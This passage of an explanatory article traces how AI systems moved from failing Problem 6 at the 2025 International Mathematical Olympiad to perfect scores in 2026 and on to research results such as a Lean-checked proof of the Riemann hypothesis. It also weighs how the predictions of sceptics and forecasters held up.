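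Proving that no layout can use fewer than 2112 tiles is harder still. Listing the column of each uncovered square, row by row, gives 2025 different numbers. If a is the length of the longest increasing sequence that can be picked out of such a list in order, and b is the length of the longest decreasing one, a layout on an n by n grid needs at least n + a + b − 3 tiles. On a 4 by 4 grid, the diagonal has a = 4 and b = 1, which gives 6, and the pinwheel has a = b = 2, which gives 5. For the full grid, the Erdős–Szekeres theorem implies that a × b is at least 2025, so a + b is at least 90 and the layout needs at least 2025 + 90 − 3 = 2112 tiles. In February 2026 lean-tom (2026), a member of the Lean community's online forum, posted a formal proof of about 4,700 lines that uses this theorem.

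At least five contestants solved Problem 6, since five got full marks on the exam. MathArena's marking scheme gave one point for a layout with the right number of tiles, and none of the models it tested earned that point.

Huang and Yang's loop also failed, with all three models. Gemini's output gave the answer 4048 and a supposed proof that no smaller number was possible. The proof relied on every tile lying entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares in its rows. The middle tile of the pinwheel is a counterexample, since the uncovered square is to its right in one row and to its left in the next. Checking a 4 by 4 grid would have quickly exposed the mistake.

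OpenAI's model apparently did better in one respect. According to Epoch AI, an OpenAI researcher said the model at least knew it didn't have the right answer. Burnham finds this plausible, because language models are decent judges of whether a solution to such a problem is correct. The trait would be valuable, since admitting failure can spare a reader hours of checking a confident false proof. But a model that gave up on every hard problem would also have admitted failure here. Measuring how well the model recognizes its own failures would require its record over many problems, including how often it doubted a correct proof.

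A system that could solve a third of all problems as hard as Problem 6 would still fail on any given one two times out of three. Bad luck is a less likely explanation when several systems failed, but they may all have failed for the same reason. Huang and Yang concluded that some kinds of complex combinatorial reasoning remained a significant hurdle. AlphaProof's two failures in 2024 support this conclusion, though the 2025 systems solved Problem 1, which was also partly combinatorial. Burnham wished for a somewhat easier problem of the same character and had in mind one from 2024, rated 35. AlphaProof had failed to solve it, and the public version of Deep Think got it wrong in all six of his attempts. These failures are better evidence than Problem 6 of a limit in the middle of the difficulty scale, although the public version of Deep Think was not the one that won gold.

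### Full marks in 2026

A year later, AI systems solved all six problems. At the July 2026 IMO in Shanghai, dots-note-3.0, a language model from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), scored 42 out of 42. Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, describes it as the lightest of a family of three models.

The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam and had to submit their answers within a time limit. RedNote said that the rules forbade any human intervention and that it submitted its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. Huawei also announced a perfect score, for a system called Celia, but the account of official grading comes from RedNote. Seven of the 666 students also got full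 marks.

The 2026 exam was probably a better test than the 2025 one. *全球首个IMO满分AI，正在研究怎么帮你搞装修、办婚礼* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the gold cutoff as 29, down from 35 in 2025. Students evidently found it harder to solve five problems completely, so a perfect score in 2026 was less likely to depend on several easy problems.

Other people gave the problems to public models. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, tried four, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported on LinkedIn that all four scored 42. Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, reported in *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 41. Such scores depend on who runs and marks the test. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, got 42 from Das but 35 from Cline. Cline also listed only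 each model's best score, which is more generous than MathArena's averages.

Even so, the change in a year is too large for differences in marking to explain. In 2025 GPT-5 finished three points below bronze, and each set of six answers cost about $50. In Cline's test, DeepSeek V4 Flash finished one point above the gold cutoff for 12 cents. The hardest problems still separated the cheaper models from the best ones. GLM 5.2, another Chinese model, got full marks on Problems 1, 4 and 5 and no points on the other three.

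## What did sceptics and people expecting early advanced AI conclude, and how have their predictions fared?

The sceptics were mostly right that the IMO results could not show whether AI would be useful in mathematical research, but evidence that it was useful came much sooner than they expected. An OpenAI model settled a well-known research problem in May 2026, ten months after the contest. In November, a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. People who had forecast research results within a year were right about the timing, though the olympiad scores alone were only weak evidence for their forecast.

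### What the sceptics argued

Marcus and Davis called the scores "awfully impressive" and accepted that they showed significant progress, but objected to the hype. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had written that the result might end up looking like a "moon-landing moment" for AI, which they found preposterous because each system had only joined a 45-way tie for 27th place in a contest for school students.

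They also dismissed a forecast that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had made before the contest. He had predicted AI "world-class mathematicians" within a year, which they called "pure fantasy". By their count, AI had proved only one theorem of even middling importance on its own, the Robbins conjecture in 1996. They wrote that only time would tell whether the IMO result mattered for research.

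Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, compared the models with himself when he arrived at Cambridge, with an IMO gold medal but unable to help any of the research mathematicians there. Olympiad problems need only school techniques, while research can require a deep understanding of modern ideas. Buzzard called it a big open question whether machines would progress from olympiad problems to research, so he was noting a lack of evidence rather than predicting failure.

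Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, stressed that IMO contestants have an average of an hour and a half for each problem, while good research takes months or years. One of his recent papers solved a problem he had been thinking about since 2017. He expected AI to have trouble with long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data, but thought it likely that many or all of these obstacles would be overcome during his career. He also said the gold-medal result obviously did not make it clear that AI would soon prove the Riemann hypothesis.

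### Was it a gain of only one point?

Buzzard also argued that the year had brought a gain of one point relative to the gold cutoff. DeepMind finished one point below the cutoff in 2024 and exactly on it in 2025. Unlike the raw gain of seven points, this comparison adjusts for the exam's difficulty, because the cutoff tends to rise when students find the exam easier.

But the measure is very coarse. If DeepMind's model had solved one fewer problem in 2025, the same calculation would have shown a six-point decline, and if it had solved one more, an eight-point gain.

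The difficulty ratings support Buzzard's view, since the rating of the hardest problem solved fell from 40 to 25 on the MOHS scale. The test conditions count against it, because DeepMind no longer needed human translators or up to three days for one problem, 16 times the length of an exam session. Elapsed time is a poor measure of the computing used, but the change in conditions was still large, and comparing scores does not show it.

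### What the optimists expected

Alexander Wei saw the result as the latest step in a series. He estimated how long top human solvers need for a problem on each of four tests:

| Test | Time per problem |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 0.1 minutes |
| MATH (short contest problems) | 1 minute |
| AIME | 10 minutes |
| IMO | 100 minutes |

Mowshowitz asked why anyone would expect progress to stop at 100-minute problems. He accepted that a system that can solve these may fail on much longer ones, but thought the later steps to longer problems would probably be easier. He thought a system that could handle a million minutes of work, about eight years full-time, could probably handle a billion without fundamental changes.

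Four tests chosen by one of the model's developers are a weak basis for a forecast, and the series doesn't indicate how long each step takes. Wei's record also shows how hard such forecasts are. In 2021 he predicted that AI would score 30% on MATH by July 2025, and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

Junehyuk Jung, a mathematician at Brown University and visiting researcher at DeepMind, said that mathematicians were less than a year away from using AI to solve open research problems. He reasoned that a system able to solve hard problems in natural language could collaborate with mathematicians. Reuters reported his comments in *Google and OpenAI's AI models win milestone gold at International Mathematical Olympiad*, carried by the South China Morning Post.

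### The forecasts by Yudkowsky and Christiano

Forecasts of the first AI gold had been getting earlier for years. The median date on one public forecasting question was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024. The best-known disagreement was between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected more gradual progress.

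Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the terms. He gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano later treated the two numbers as exactly 8% and 16% for scoring. The evidence from each outcome depends on the ratio of the probabilities that the two men had given it:

| Outcome | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Ratio | Evidence |
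|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold by 2025 | 16% | 8% | 2 | log₂ 2 = 1 bit for Yudkowsky |
| No AI wins gold | 84% | 92% | 1.10 | log₂ 1.10 ≈ 0.13 bits for Christiano |

By this calculation, someone who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally would give Yudkowsky's view a weight of 67% after an AI won gold. If no AI had won gold, the weight on Christiano's view would have risen only to 52%, because both men had thought a gold unlikely. Christiano confirmed the outcome when a prediction market on the question resolved to yes.

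One bit is weak evidence, and even that may overstate what the result showed. Christiano first suggested that people reweight the two forecasters in this way, but he moved the suggestion to a footnote after a reader objected. Neither man had thought carefully about the IMO, so the result mostly compared two quick guesses about olympiad problems. Yudkowsky also thought a gold medal was unlikely, giving it a 16% chance. Someone who gave it a 30% chance would have gained nearly two bits over Christiano.

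Christiano also estimated how a gold would change his views. His probability of transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution) by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%. That would double the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, so he was again treating a gold as one bit of evidence. His probability of a hard takeoff, a very abrupt jump in AI's power, might rise from 30% to 50%.

He said in advance that he would update less if AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. He was more confident that the hardest IMO problems, especially unusual ones, would be very hard for machines. Gold was a noisier test of that belief, because one of the four exams was fairly likely to contain enough problems that happened to suit a machine. The 2025 exam comes close to the lucky year he had in mind, since only its last problem had a difficulty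 rating above 25.

Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem by 2025, and by his definition none did. He counted Problem 6 as the hardest, unless it was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case he counted Problem 3. The 2024 exam fit that exception, and AlphaProof solved Problem 6 but not Problem 3. AI systems got full marks in 2026, one year after his deadline.

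### From olympiad problems to research

On a weak reading, Jung's forecast was already true when he made it. By late May 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), a team had tried AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, on 67 research problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest. Team member Javier Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months.

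A stronger reading of the prediction came true two months before the deadline. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved a question about the planar unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had believed for nearly 80 years that the best arrangements look roughly like square grids, and the model disproved this. Marcus (2026), in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, called the result "clearly impressive". On 21 May, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't*, reported that their agent had solved nine open Erdős problems.

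Jung was therefore right, but the IMO result supported him only in part. Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent checked each step in Lean, and AlphaEvolve searches for better programs, so neither relied only on the natural-language reasoning he had emphasised. He also worked with DeepMind and may have had better evidence than the public scores.

Schmidt's forecast is harder to judge because "world-class mathematician" is vague. By the middle of 2026, no AI could do everything a leading mathematician does, but systems were solving problems that had defeated leading mathematicians. Schmidt's forecast therefore described the coming year better than "pure fantasy" did. Marcus and Davis had relied on AI's record since 1996, which was a poor guide to how a new kind of system would perform.

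Buzzard's open question soon had an answer. On 1 October 2026, in a post on his blog Xena titled *To grieve, or not to grieve?*, he wrote that language models were "solving hard problems which humans could not". He was extremely excited, but many of his colleagues were upset. Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Buzzard's caution in 2025 was not a mistake, since he had said only that nobody yet knew.

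### Litt's bet and the length of a problem

Litt had made a firmer prediction in March 2025, when he bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu $750 against $250 that by 2030 AI would not be able to write, on its own, number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top mathematics journals. At those odds, Litt would lose money on average if AI's chance of success was above 25%.

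He conceded the bet in August 2026, after OpenAI announced ten new results from its Astra model. No AI had yet met the terms, but he expected one to do so very soon. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, he said he had been wrong about the timelines and wrong to assume that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. He said the high-quality work that models were doing was still "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do.

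Litt's explanation is that models still lack many of the skills people use in research, but some of those skills turned out to be unnecessary. Models can compensate because they far exceed people in other ways, such as how much mathematics they know. By September, Litt (2026) was describing AI systems as "autonomously resolving major open questions" in *A beginning for mathematics*, and expected progress to continue at the same pace for another year.

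This explanation also helps in judging the forecasts based on problem length. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. On METR's largely software tasks, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The next step in Wei's series would be 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, so Mowshowitz was right to expect the trend to continue, at least if software is a fair guide.

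The trend did not predict what happened in mathematics, though. At METR's pace, models would need almost two more years to get from 27 hours to 2,000, about a year of full-time work, yet they had already solved problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. Litt was right that research takes people a very long time, but that was a poor guide to how soon a machine could do it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

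The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that all of the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. AI approached it in stages during 2026:

- **August:** Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis and failed. It did raise the proportion of zeros that mathematicians could prove to be on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%.
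- **October:** Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covered an AI proof of a weaker statement, which keeps the zeros within a narrower strip around the line than mathematicians could previously prove. Human experts had worked through the proof, and one called its implications "staggering".
- **November:** Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had made with Claude.

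*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis consists of 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper in English. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) explains that the Lean community's checks matched four questions Buzzard had posted eight days earlier: whether the Lean version of the hypothesis means the same as the ordinary one, whether the code compiles, whether its conclusion is that theorem, and whether the proof exploits a flaw in Lean itself. The proof passed within a day. But nobody had yet understood it, and *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

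Litt's remark about this problem had stood for 16 months. It was still reasonable in July 2025, because five olympiad proofs gave no clear sign that such a result was coming. According to Yudkowsky, one week before Alpöge released his proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but compared it to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which in his view didn't generalise to much else. He made two main arguments:

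1. **Claude needed an expert.** Alpöge guided it for months, and Marcus doubts that current AI could have found the proof alone. Claude's failure in August fits this. However, Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and Torres cites a Quanta report that most of the results in OpenAI's large October release came from a single prompt. Marcus may be right about this proof, but AI doesn't need months of expert guidance for all research mathematics.
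2. **Mathematics has unusual resources.** Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on its library of over two million lines of formal mathematics. Medicine and business have nothing comparable, and it is much harder to verify an answer there.

Marcus also objected that the proof was 250,000 pages long and, as far as he had heard, introduced no new techniques. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called the page count a joke and that the real figure is about 60,000. It was too early to say whether the proof contained new techniques, because nobody had read it through.

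Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a much more alarming conclusion from Yudkowsky. After earlier AI proofs, people could reasonably ask whether AI was just solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. That is harder to argue about the Riemann hypothesis because, Yudkowsky says, people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything that people can definitively test, including improving AI.

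Marcus and Yudkowsky both think these methods work best where people can check the results, but they disagree about how much work that includes. Marcus quotes a commentator's point that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract. Yudkowsky is worried about AI research, where engineers can test many ideas by experiment. Both could be right about their examples, in which case AI could speed up its own development well before it became reliable at ordinary office work.
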